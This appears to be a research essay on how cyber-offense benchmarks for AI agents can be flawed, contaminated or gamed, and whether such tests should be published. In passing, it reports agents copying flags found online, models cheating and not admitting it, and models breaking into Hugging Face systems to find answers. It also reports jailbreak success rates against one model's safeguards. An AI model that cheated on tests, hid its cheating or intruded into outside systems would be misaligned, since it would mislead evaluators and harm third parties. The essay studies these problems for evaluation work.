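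Shortcuts are easiest to see in items that an agent can guess. One example from METR is a forensics task with a yes-or-no answer, which a model that knows nothing about forensics gets right half the time. METR's solution is to ask for a random ten-character string instead. Other shortcuts depend on details of the environment, such as a solution file that the author forgot to delete. METR wanted authors to use technical means, such as file permissions, to prevent cheating, so that nobody would have to read every transcript.

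In a hacking test, finding a shortcut can itself take hacking skill, for example if an agent breaks into the grading software to get the flag. Testers should report such runs separately, as ExploitGym did with flags that agents got through an unrelated flaw.

Grading errors can occur even when the environment works correctly. METR asked for graders that tolerate small differences in format, such as a number submitted as text. Some graders track an agent's progress by comparing its commands with a list of expected steps. Happe and Cito point out that an agent may fail to get credit under this method because it used the newer version of a listed tool. A model trained on more recent data could therefore score worse.

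In 2025 researchers published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines for finding faults in the tasks and graders of agent tests. They applied it to CVE-Bench, which tests agents on serious flaws in real web applications and has a particularly complex grader. The resulting changes reduced the test's overestimation of agents' performance by 33%.

Faults in other tests have made models seem either more or less capable than they are. KernelBench, a programming test, overestimated by about 31% how often models' code was correct, because it did not test enough unusual cases. OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, underestimated performance in one section by 28% after the websites it used changed.

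### How faults change a score

Suppose 8% of a set's items are unsolvable and another 5% have a shortcut that every model finds. The other 87% work properly, and a model solves a share p of them. Its score is 0.05 + 0.87p.

| True success rate | Score on the faulty set |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 60% | 57% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 100% | 92% |

The model with a true rate of 60% scores about 57%. The error is small because the shortcuts, which raise the score, partly offset the unsolvable items, which lower it. If the test makers removed only the shortcuts, the score would fall to about 55%. Fixing only the faults that raise scores can therefore make a test less accurate.

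This set overstates the ability of models with a true rate below about 38% and understates the ability of those above it. It most understates the strongest models, which matter most for a decision about release. Even a perfect model would score only 92%, so it would escape a developer's rule to restrict any model that scored at least 95%. Unexploitable flaws could limit scores on ExploitGym in the same way.

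Someone who knows the fault rates can correct an average score by subtracting 0.05 and dividing the result by 0.87. This works less well for comparing models, because they may not find shortcuts equally often. If one model finds all the shortcuts and another finds a fifth of them, their scores will differ by four points even if they are equally good at the remaining items.

Spot checks can be enough to estimate the fault rate in a set of thousands of items, but the makers of a small set need to check every item. In a set of 40 items, a fault rate of 8% means about three faulty items. An auditor who checks ten items at random has about a 41% chance of missing all three.

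### Humanity's Last Exam

The largest experiment with paid contributions is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions rather than a hacking test. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected the questions from nearly 1,000 experts. The prizes totalled $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The organisers published the 2,500 questions and kept others private to detect models fitted to the public ones.

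Contributors first had to show that leading models could not answer their question. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 of these produced questions that the models failed to answer, which then went to human reviewers. The reviewers, who had graduate degrees, worked in two rounds. They did not have to verify the full solution if this would take more than five minutes, as it often would for questions at this level.

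Selecting questions that models get wrong also selects questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, and no model gave the answer in that key. All 3,500 would have passed the first stage and made up 27% of the 13,000 questions that passed. The reviewers would then have needed to remove most of the 3,500 to bring the error rate back down to 5%.

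In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, done with one of its own AI agents and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

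Phan and colleagues responded by revising their paper and commissioning another review of questions in biology, chemistry and health. In this review, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one expert's disagreement was enough to count against a question, a rule the organisers considered close to FutureHouse's method. They estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set.

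The organisers also defended some of the disputed questions. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that settled the matter, but the others had missed it. Some answers came from contributors' own experiments, so reviewers could not confirm them by searching the literature. Some multiple-choice questions asked for the most plausible option, which an expert could mistake for a claim that the option was certainly right.

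These are good reasons to use several reviewers and to let authors reply, and they explain much of the gap between the two estimates. But even the organisers' lower figure is high for a test meant to measure the best models. If the experts were right about all of the 15.4%, a model that knew every correct answer would score only about 85%.

Later checks suggest that many errors remained. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions, 16 of which had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. The reviewers chose questions that required multi-step reasoning, so the sample does not represent the whole exam, but the error rate is close to the organisers' own estimate.

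Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tried to check and repair the whole set. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. The revised and unsettled questions make up 73% of the set, but not all of them necessarily had wrong answers, because some revisions may have corrected only the wording or notation and the unsettled questions may be sound. Still, the eight models they tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised set. On questions where the original statement or answer had been wrong, the gain was 30 to 40 points.

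Some of that increase could come from how the questions were corrected. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops its own models, and they used several models' answers to find suspicious questions and suggest corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but they could have been more likely to notice an error when the models agreed on a different answer. Errors that the models shared would then have remained, making the revised set look slightly easier than it is.

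CTF tasks are less prone to wrong answer keys than multiple-choice sets such as CyberMetric, because whoever writes a CTF task also creates its flag, which leaves no scientific dispute about the correct answer. The selection problem affects both kinds of test, since models fail a CTF task with a missing file just as they fail a question with a wrong key. An organiser who pays for hacking tasks that no current model can solve will therefore receive a disproportionate number of broken ones, and needs to pay for a human solution to each task.

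Humanity's Last Exam also offered rewards for reporting errors after release, and recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full. FutureHouse, the physics reviewers and Alibaba could do their own checks because the questions and answers were public. The owner of a private set has to arrange and pay for all such checks, and outsiders have to trust the result.

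## Contamination and looked-up answers

Outsiders can audit Humanity's Last Exam because its answers are public, but public answers can also help a model pass a test it should have failed. A model may have memorised the answers from its training data, or an agent may find them online during the test. A model may also have been trained on so many similar puzzles that its score overstates how well it would do against real targets.

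Contamination usually means that a test's items or solutions were in a model's training data, so the model may have memorised the answers. CAISI uses a separate term, solution contamination, for cases where an agent gets information during the test that it was not meant to have. Using items written after the model's training ended prevents memorisation, but an agent with internet access can still look up a solution if someone has posted one. Cutting off internet access prevents these look-ups but doesn't stop a model from using memorised answers.

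### Reused puzzles and live competitions

Hacking puzzles are especially prone to contamination because players publish write-ups of their solutions after a contest. NYU CTF Bench reuses challenges from 2017 to 2023, so the data used to train models in 2024 could include both the challenges and the write-ups.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tests agents on puzzles that nobody has published yet by entering the agents in hacking competitions while these are running. The agents share one account, because separate accounts would fill the scoreboard with fake teams. A program between the agents and the competition shows each agent only its own progress, so that it can't see which challenges the others have solved. The program sends the organisers the first correct flag for each challenge and checks later submissions itself.

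Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on challenges from five live online competitions held in the summer of 2025. They ran each model with two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, and allowed up to three attempts per challenge, each costing at most about $3. All six combinations did better on 180 reused challenges from NYU CTF Bench, solving 14.4% of them on average, compared with 6.3% of the live ones.

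The live challenges may simply have been harder. As a rough check, Lee and colleagues compared the weights that CTFtime, a website that tracks hacking competitions, gives to each event. These averaged 31.6 for the NYU events and 39.6 for the live ones, which suggests that the live events were somewhat harder. But CTFtime bases its weights on participation, placings and community votes, so they are a weak guide to the difficulty of individual challenges. The weights of the live events also varied widely, with two at 55 and 69 and the other three below 25.

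The event with a weight of 55 was SekaiCTF, one of the competitions Cybench draws its tasks from. Five of the six combinations did not appear on its scoreboard, presumably because they solved nothing. This contest alone does not explain the whole gap, because the published percentages imply 176 live challenges in all, and without SekaiCTF's 37 the live average would still be at most about 8%.

### Two estimates of the effect of memory

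Lee and colleagues also tried to measure memorisation without changing the puzzles. They reran D-CIPHER on NYU CTF Bench and told it not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash combined, the number of solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This is a relative drop of 29%, compared with 57% from reused to live challenges.

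The two figures differ partly because they cover different models and scaffolds. The table shows only D-CIPHER with the two models that were run on both tests.

| Test | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| NYU CTF Bench, normal prompt | 13.6% |
| NYU CTF Bench, told not to use prior knowledge | 9.7% |
| Live competitions | 5.4% |

The instruction accounts for 3.9 percentage points of the 8.2-point difference between the first and last rows. The other 4.3 points could come from harder puzzles, or from write-ups the model recalled and used despite the instruction, since a model can't reliably distinguish recalled ideas from its own reasoning.

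The instruction could also have made the models worse at hacking, because a ban on pre-trained knowledge, taken literally, covers everything a model knows about security. Some of the 29% drop may therefore come from lost skill rather than from losing access to memorized answers. The sample is also small. If the two sets of results were independent, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 49 to 35 about 10% of the time, although comparing the results challenge by challenge would be more sensitive.

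Memorisation probably raised the scores on NYU CTF Bench, but neither experiment shows by how much. The raw gap overestimates the effect if the live puzzles were harder, and the experiment with the instruction could overestimate or underestimate it. Lee and colleagues call their analysis "suggestive rather than conclusive".

### Matching a new set to an old one

A fairer comparison needs new items that are as hard as the old ones. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for making them. Researchers write a new set of items, called a retro-holdout, years after the original dataset, and imitate the original so closely that the new set could have been part of it. This differs from a normal holdout, which is a random part of a dataset that its makers keep back from the start.

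The new set has to pass four tests. Models trained before the original came out must do about equally well on both sets. Items in the two sets must be similar in meaning, as measured by software that turns text into numbers. Neither people nor a language model trained for the task may do better than chance at telling old items from new ones. The researchers reject the new set if any test finds a statistically significant difference.

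Haimes and colleagues applied this to part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. People shown two old questions and one new one picked out the new one 31% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. The researchers then tested twenty models on both sets. Some scored as much as 16 percentage points higher on the old, public questions. The gap was 11 points for GPT-4 and 8.5 for the small open-weight model Mistral 7B.

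Passing the four tests does not prove that the sets are equally hard. For two of the three older models, the estimated difference in difficulty had an uncertainty of more than seven points. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain the largest gaps, but it could explain a gap of a few points. Still, the tests are much stricter than a comparison of event weights. Haimes and colleagues also ran them on GSM1k, which other researchers had written to imitate a well-known set of school maths problems, and found it distinguishable from the original.

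*Benchmark Inflation* does not test the method on hacking tasks, and the method would be difficult to apply to most existing CTF sets. The check on difficulty needs models that are older than the test but can solve some of it. No language model from before 2017 could attempt a CTF challenge, and even GPT-4 solved very few of the challenges in NYU CTF Bench. If an old model solves nothing in either set, the sets pass the check even if one is far harder than the other.

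The retro-holdout method would work better for recent sets, because models from early 2026 can already solve some hard items. For example, it could have helped explain why GPT-6 Astra did so much worse on OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench. But someone would have to write dozens of matching tasks and keep them private, since models can memorise a published retro-holdout like any other public set.

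### Canary strings

Test makers can also try to keep their items out of training data by adding a canary string to the test's files. A canary string is a unique marker, usually a long random code. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the string, at least one such document remained in its training data.

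The practice of marking test data with a string, so that developers can find the data and remove it from training sets, began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Many later datasets included BIG-bench's string within their own strings, so that a developer who filtered for the original would remove them too. But this only works if developers know about the string and choose to filter for it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that it can't stop a developer who wants to train on the test to raise a score.

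Developers do not reliably filter for canary strings. The blog post *reasons to care about canary strings* lists five models that have reproduced one: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's public statements often suggest that it does filter for them, and the post does not explain how one got into Opus 4.5.

Google has confirmed that it does not use canary strings to filter its training data. It searches the data for the text of test questions instead. The post argues that this is weaker, but a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger, because it catches copied questions even on pages without a canary string. However, a canary string can flag a discussion that gives away the answer without quoting the question, which text matching would miss. The commenter would use both methods, which seems right.

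Another post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, notes that Gemini 3 Pro can output the BIG-bench string and concludes that Google probably trained the model on a broad set of test data. This evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because blog posts about AI testing sometimes include the string, and a model could learn it from them without seeing any test items. A model's inability to output the string doesn't show that it wasn't trained on test data either, because a developer could delete the string and keep the rest of the file.

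*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate, attaches a canary string to every private item to detect leaks, but the same string is also in its public files. If a model reproduces the string and its developers never had access to the public files, *AgentFairBench* concludes that the private items leaked. In practice, it would be hard to establish that a developer had never collected a public web page. Using different strings for the public files and the private items would avoid this problem.

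Canary strings are of little help for most CTF sets, because competition players wrote up their solutions before anyone turned the puzzles into a test for AI, and those pages don't contain the string. The strings are more useful for items written specifically for a test, but even then they don't stop an agent from looking up an answer during the test.

### Answers found during the test

When Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, but the logs contained 71 cases of what the researchers call cheating. In 63 cases the agent copied the flag from a website or other outside source, and in eight it followed a published write-up. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every flag.

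These 71 cases could account for the whole improvement, since the percentages correspond to 68 and 130 solved challenges across the three models, an increase of 62. But the agent might have solved some of these challenges anyway, so part of the gain could still have a legitimate source, such as reading documentation.

The 71 cases were looked-up answers, not memorized ones. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) mislabels them in a table as "memorization events" and reports that removing them cut success by 29%, but that figure comes from the separate experiment in which the prompt banned prior knowledge.

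How often agents look up answers also depends on the prompt. Lee and colleagues required their agents to begin with a web search, and an example plan in one of the prompts included researching "techniques and solutions". Agents without such encouragement would probably have copied fewer answers.

Agents sometimes copy answers without being told to. CAISI reviewed logs of its earlier tests on Cybench, in which the prompt neither told agents to look for solutions nor forbade it. GPT-5 had solved challenges with answers it found online in three instances, and o3 in one. CAISI found no successful cases among the other models, most of which were older or less capable. Agents also often tried to guess flags, but never succeeded.

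By July 2026, AISI had reported that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. According to CyberScoop, the cheating included searching the internet for solutions. AISI also counts other shortcuts as cheating, such as attacking systems outside the task, so some of the models may not have looked up answers.

Blocking the internet completely would prevent most look-ups but could also understate a model's ability, because real attackers read documentation, download tools and search for known weaknesses. But they can't find a page containing the secret they want to steal, or a guide to breaking into the particular company they are targeting. CAISI compromises in its hacking tests by letting agents install software packages and visit approved websites. It also now states the rules in the prompt, because an agent that looks up a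 flag has not clearly broken a rule if it was never told not to.

Replacing the flags each time a task starts would be another partial remedy. It would have made the 63 copied flags in Lee and colleagues' experiment useless, but the eight write-ups might still have worked, because a write-up explains the method as well as giving the flag.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 its models, while being tested on ExploitGym, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions. Test makers should therefore not rely on a private database to keep answers safe. For tests of the strongest models, the solutions should not be on any system that the agent could conceivably reach, including those of other companies.

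Reviewers also need the solutions, which makes it harder to keep them out of public view. CAISI uses AI models to search logs for cheating, and these models were much more reliable when they could compare the agent's actions with the intended solution. CAISI suggests that test makers could share solutions only on request, or make them harder for automated programs to collect.

### Tracing each flag to its source

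Reading the logs can also show how much of a score came from actual hacking. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of 1,056 flags recovered by six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models had attempted 240 challenges from Cybench and three other sets.

The CTF-Abacus system puts an agent's actions in order and looks for the first real attack on the target and the first appearance of the flag. If the flag comes from the target after an attack, the system counts it as a genuine solve. If it comes from the target without an attack, the agent may have found it lying exposed. If the flag first appears in the model's own reasoning, a person checks whether the model worked it out or remembered it.

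AI judges from two companies labelled the steps. Security researchers then reviewed 92 cases without seeing the AI verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts on genuine solves and 86.7% of the verdicts on cases where the system had found no attack.

| How the agent got the flag | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| Attacked the target | 72.9% |
| Worked it out by reasoning, without a visible attack | 10.9% |
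| Neither | 16.2% |

Most of the flags in the last row, 151 of them, were exposed in the test environment, while the agents had remembered or looked up only 17. On this evidence, badly built items inflate scores far more than contamination does. Cybench had the highest share of unsupported flags, at 31%, even though the agents recovered flags in only about 36% of their runs on it.

However, 17 is probably an underestimate of contamination, because the method is good at catching remembered flags but not remembered techniques. A model that remembers a write-up can follow its steps to attack the target, and the log will then look like a genuine solve. Live competitions and retro-holdouts can detect both kinds of memorisation, because a model can't have memorised the solution to a puzzle that didn't exist when it was trained.

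Two of the cases Milner and colleagues describe began with a broken environment. Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target of one Cybench challenge, so it found the organisers' published solution and took the flag from that. In a challenge from another set, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the file it was supposed to analyse. It called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag from memory. Faulty challenges normally lower a model's score, but here both models got full marks for challenges that were impossible to complete as intended.

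Counting only flags that followed an attack lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 points. It also reordered the models, with a correlation of only 0.60 between the old and new rankings. This stricter rule is somewhat unfair because it excludes the 10.9% of flags that models worked out legitimately. In some cryptography puzzles, for example, the whole task is to work out the answer. A fairer score would include those flags and exclude only the 16.2%.

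### Practice on similar puzzles

A model that has trained on hundreds of similar puzzles can do well on a test without having seen any of its answers. In a review of 81 papers on AI systems for penetration testing, He and colleagues found that CTF platforms are now used to train agents as well as test them. One such project, CTF-Dojo, packages 658 challenges in a form that agents can run. Milner and colleagues report that training on 486 successful runs raised agents' scores by up to 11.6 percentage points.

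Human players also prepare for competitions by solving old puzzles, and this is not usually considered cheating. If a model has learned to recognise a type of weakness and can exploit it in a program it has never seen, it has a skill an attacker could use. A dangerous-capability evaluation should count that skill, however the model acquired it.

After practice, a score misleads people who take it as evidence of something broader. Suppose training raises a model's score by 15 points on an old CTF set, 10 points on new CTF puzzles, and one point on flaws in real software. If the two CTF sets are equally hard, the extra five points on the old set probably come from memory. The other ten are real skill, but mostly skill at CTF puzzles. Someone who used the old set to judge the danger to real software would greatly overestimate how much it had increased.

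Live competitions can't expose this last problem, because their puzzles are new but still follow CTF conventions. To detect it, testers would have to compare results on CTF tasks with results on real software or cyber ranges, before and after the training.

It is also hard to tell practice from contamination when training and test items come from the same source. For example, He and colleagues list a small model, Cipher, whose makers trained it on 300 write-ups from Hack The Box, the largest source of Cybench's tasks. Before running Cybench on a model trained this way, evaluators would have to check that none of the write-ups covered those tasks or close variants.

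Training on puzzles can also teach the wrong skill. Milner and colleagues point out that CTF-Dojo accepts a run as a good example if it ends with the correct flag, without checking how the agent got it. In their own study, about 14% of the flags had been left in the open. If a training set had the same proportion, roughly one example in seven would teach the model to look for exposed flags.

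## What publication gives to safety testing

Publishing a test set lets models memorise its answers and lets agents look them up, so publication needs benefits that make up for this. Supporters of openness say it lets outsiders check what developers report and makes results from different testers comparable. They also say it lets small institutes and academics run tests they could not have built, brings in more people to look for faults in the items, and allows anyone to test an open-weight model whose maker has not done so. Only some of these benefits require the items themselves to be public, since published results are enough for the rest.

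### The Kimi K3 assessment

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 using a public test alongside a private one. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, four days before that date.

Lee and Brumley (2026) built the public test, *ExploitBench*, from 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent receives a short description of a flaw and the code that fixed it, and has to turn the flaw into an attack on an ordinary release of V8 with every defence switched on.

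The score counts how many of 16 steps the agent completes. The steps range from reaching the faulty code, through crashing the program and gaining limited control of its memory, to running any code the attacker chooses. An automated checker tests each step. For example, it hides a random number in memory and checks whether the agent's attack can read it. The scoring therefore needs no AI judge, and an agent can't pass just by claiming that its attack worked.

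Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model at hacking. K3 did not gain full control with any of the 41 flaws, so its whole score came from earlier steps. The leading models gained full control with 20 flaws on average.

The institutes also used The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, but they describe only ExploitBench as public. On the network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. The order was the same on ExploitBench. Moonshot later published K3's parameters under a custom licence, according to TechInformed, so outsiders can now repeat the ExploitBench test, but they have to trust AISI about the network results.

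The case also shows a risk of relying on public sets, because testers in a hurry will use whichever set they can run, even if it covers only one skill. CAISI based its overall cyber score for K3 on ExploitBench alone, so the score's margin of error is unusually wide.

### Checking a developer's claims

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described a leap in both finding flaws and exploiting them. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 was about as good. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI examined the dispute by combining published scores on about fifteen tests into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 three months ahead (1 to 5). Some of the sceptics had looked at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

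Epoch could not settle the claim about finding flaws, because no test of that skill was still hard enough. It looked instead at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, so people may have found more flaws simply because they searched more. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A test with a fixed budget could have separated the effect of the model's ability from that of the extra spending. This contrast is good evidence that public tests help outsiders check claims, provided the tests are hard enough.

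The main weakness is that outsiders could rerun the tests, but not on every model the researchers used. Lee and Brumley tested Mythos Preview under an agreement with Anthropic. Wang and colleagues ran their main ExploitGym experiments through programmes that give trusted testers access to models without safeguards. Lee and Brumley published the transcripts of the publicly available models, but not Mythos Preview's. Readers can therefore study how GPT-5.5 failed, but must trust the researchers' report that Mythos Preview gained full control with 18 of the 41 flaws. That is still better than relying on Anthropic's own tests, because academics chose the items and the scoring rules.

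Public tests can also help readers see when a claim means little. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), scored 84.5% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) presented this as a narrow win. The difference is about 11 of 1,507 tasks. If the two sets of results were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time.

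### Making results comparable

Testers who use the same dataset may still run different tests. According to Epoch AI, for example, OpenAI runs only 34 of the 40 web applications in CVE-Bench and gives the model neither the source code nor a description of the flaw. For the problems it selected from NYU CTF Bench, OpenAI reports pass@12, which readers can't compare with another company's single-attempt score.

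The scaffold also affects results. On one flaw, GPT-5.5 fell just short of full control with Lee and Brumley's plain scaffold but achieved it with OpenAI's own command-line tool. For their main results, Lee and Brumley gave every model the same six tools and 300 turns, with one round of reasoning and one action per turn. They avoided a time limit because it penalises models that respond slowly. Under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, the number of turns differed between models by a factor of about eight. A turn limit, however, favours models that reason more in each turn.

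Publishing the items and the set-up lets readers notice such differences and sometimes correct for them. Epoch could not do this for a private web-hacking test by the security company XBOW because it could not confirm any details beyond a published chart. Private tests can still give comparable results if one organisation controls the set-up. Irregular confirmed to Epoch that different developers' scores on its CyScenarioBench are comparable. Comparability therefore depends mainly on using the same set-up, and publication makes this easier for testers who have no other connection.

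### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers can also use Epoch's index to estimate how soon anyone can download a model with dangerous abilities. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3's score as 160. GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, released in April, scored 162 and 165. The leading closed models in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171.

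The six-to-seven-month gap runs from those spring releases to the date of the estimate. Measured to GLM-5.3's release in August, the gap would be only about four to five months.

The index combines public and private tests. In June the public ones included Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CVE-Bench and two older, easier sets, InterCode-CTF and NL2Bash. The private ones included AISI's CTF tasks and ranges, OpenAI's ranges, CyScenarioBench and XBOW's test. Epoch read some of AISI's results off published charts. One of the fifteen tests, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, measures defence. Epoch may have changed the list by October. Few models have been run on every test, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

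Developers can also tune their models to public tests. Epoch AI says of its general index that open-weight developers may do this more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the leaders than they are. AISI's private tests are a useful check because developers can't train on the items. In July, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months from tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. If tuning had greatly distorted Epoch's estimate, AISI should have found a clearly longer gap than Epoch did. The two estimates cover different models and dates, so this is only moderate evidence that the effect is small.

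### Testing by small groups

A university project can influence government testing. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, invited proposals for agent tests in 2023 and funded several, including Cybench. The British and American institutes then used Cybench to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

In 2025 the same funder called for better capability evaluations, offering most projects between $200,000 and $5 million. It argued that existing tests were too easy and covered too few risks, and that many could at best suggest that a model was safe. It wanted tests on which a high score would be compelling evidence of danger. It said Cybench measured only a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability, because it did not test whether a model could find the most valuable unknown flaws. The funder wanted new hacking tests to cover a whole attack and relate scores to what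 particular kinds of attackers can do.

The call also warned that outside testers already had trouble getting access to models and that tighter security would make this worse. Public test items do not solve that problem, because an academic who runs ExploitBench on the public version of a closed model may measure the model's safeguards rather than its hacking ability.

Researchers can test open-weight models without asking permission, but they still have to pay to run them. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). At one byte per parameter, it needs 320 gigabytes of memory just to load, so most small groups would have to rent hardware or pay a hosting company.

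### Faults that outsiders find

Epoch found that about 5% of CyberGym's flaws had overly vague descriptions, so it treated 95% as the maximum score. It suspects this correction is too small, because the prompt does not make clear that a crash from a different flaw won't count.

Epoch needed to know what share of the flaws in ExploitGym could be exploited. The test's makers told Epoch privately that they thought 60 to 70% permitted a full attack. If the true figure is 65%, GPT-6 Astra's score of 42.4% is about two-thirds of what is achievable. This is much more informative than the raw score, but outsiders would have needed a great deal of work to estimate the exploitable share from the published items.

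Publication is also often incomplete. Mantell and Stewart report that in its October reviews, Epoch verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge another four. These were not specifically hacking tests, but the same problem can arise with any test set published without enough detail about scoring. A private set may also seem more reliable than a public one only because fewer people have looked for its faults.

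### Testing open-weight models after release

Makers of open-weight models do sometimes test them. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench and withheld the parameters during two weeks of safety evaluation with selected partners. Outsiders still found a problem with the model's safeguards, which ability scores don't measure. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but others can download the model and check the result.

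Several organisations had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2. CAISI found it well behind the strongest closed American models. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts it in a similar range to Claude Opus 4.6, though GLM-5.2 was less reliable and solved none of CyScenarioBench's challenges. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given.

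Irregular used its own private challenges, so outside testing of this kind depends more on public model weights than on public tests. Epoch AI also did without an existing benchmark when it had GLM-5.3 build attacks from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, this worked for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Public tests mainly add a common scale that outsiders can use to check the developer's figures.

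### Christiano's argument for sharing

The most general argument for openness predates most of these tests. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano encouraged the evaluation team that later became METR to publish more, including tasks, results and even some details of how its agents worked. His main reason was that underestimating models is dangerous, because a developer that underestimates its model will protect it too weakly, and governments respond largely to what models can do. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

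Christiano considered the harm of faster AI progress, since people who learn how capable models are may invest more in them. He thought this harm was smaller than it seems. He estimated that speeding up agents by one day now uses up easy improvements, which slows later progress by about half a day. He also valued a day later, when AI is more powerful, at about twice a day now. On these estimates, the loss and the gain cancel out (1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0). If later progress slowed by only a quarter of a day, half of the original harm would remain. Christiano added that AI developers already know their models well, so publication mostly informs other people. Overall, he guessed that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harms.

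Christiano also anticipated the objection that a small group should not take risks that others oppose. He believed that most AI safety researchers favoured sharing, and argued that secrecy could be catastrophic too, so neither choice was safe by default. Another likely objection was that it looks suspicious when every consideration supports the same conclusion. He replied that he had supported the team's work in the first place because he thought its benefits clearly outweighed its harms.

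The argument is less convincing for hacking tests. Christiano focused on the risk of AI systems taking over, so his ratio leaves out the help that publication gives criminals. Much of his case also supports publishing results while keeping the test items private. He also considered agents built from language models unusually safe, partly because he thought they would avoid steps that people found unacceptable. Agents' cheating and break-ins in 2026 have greatly weakened that premise, although his estimate of five to ten did not depend on it.

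A narrower position is to publish evaluations but keep the strongest agents closed. Developers could still test their models, and researchers could still train agents to refuse dangerous actions, without giving anyone a finished hacking agent. But public scores may then be too low. Anyone who ran GPT-5.5 only with ExploitBench's plain scaffold would have wrongly concluded that it could not gain full control with any of the flaws. Christiano would have shared small improvements in agent design where they were hard to separate from the results.

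### When decisions rest on private tests

Public tests now have little direct influence on decisions about the strongest closed models. For example, AISI relied on a private range, Zero Energy, when it supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of GPT-6.2 Astra. ExploitBench could not have added much, because the older GPT-6 Astra had already scored 100% on it.

Public sets remain useful for weaker models, including open-weight ones, and they can also link private tests. Suppose an institute reports that model A completes 60% of its private range, and a company reports that model B completes 40% of a different one. Nobody can tell whether A is the better model or had the easier test. Statistical methods such as item response theory can put the two tests on one scale only if the tests share some items or models.

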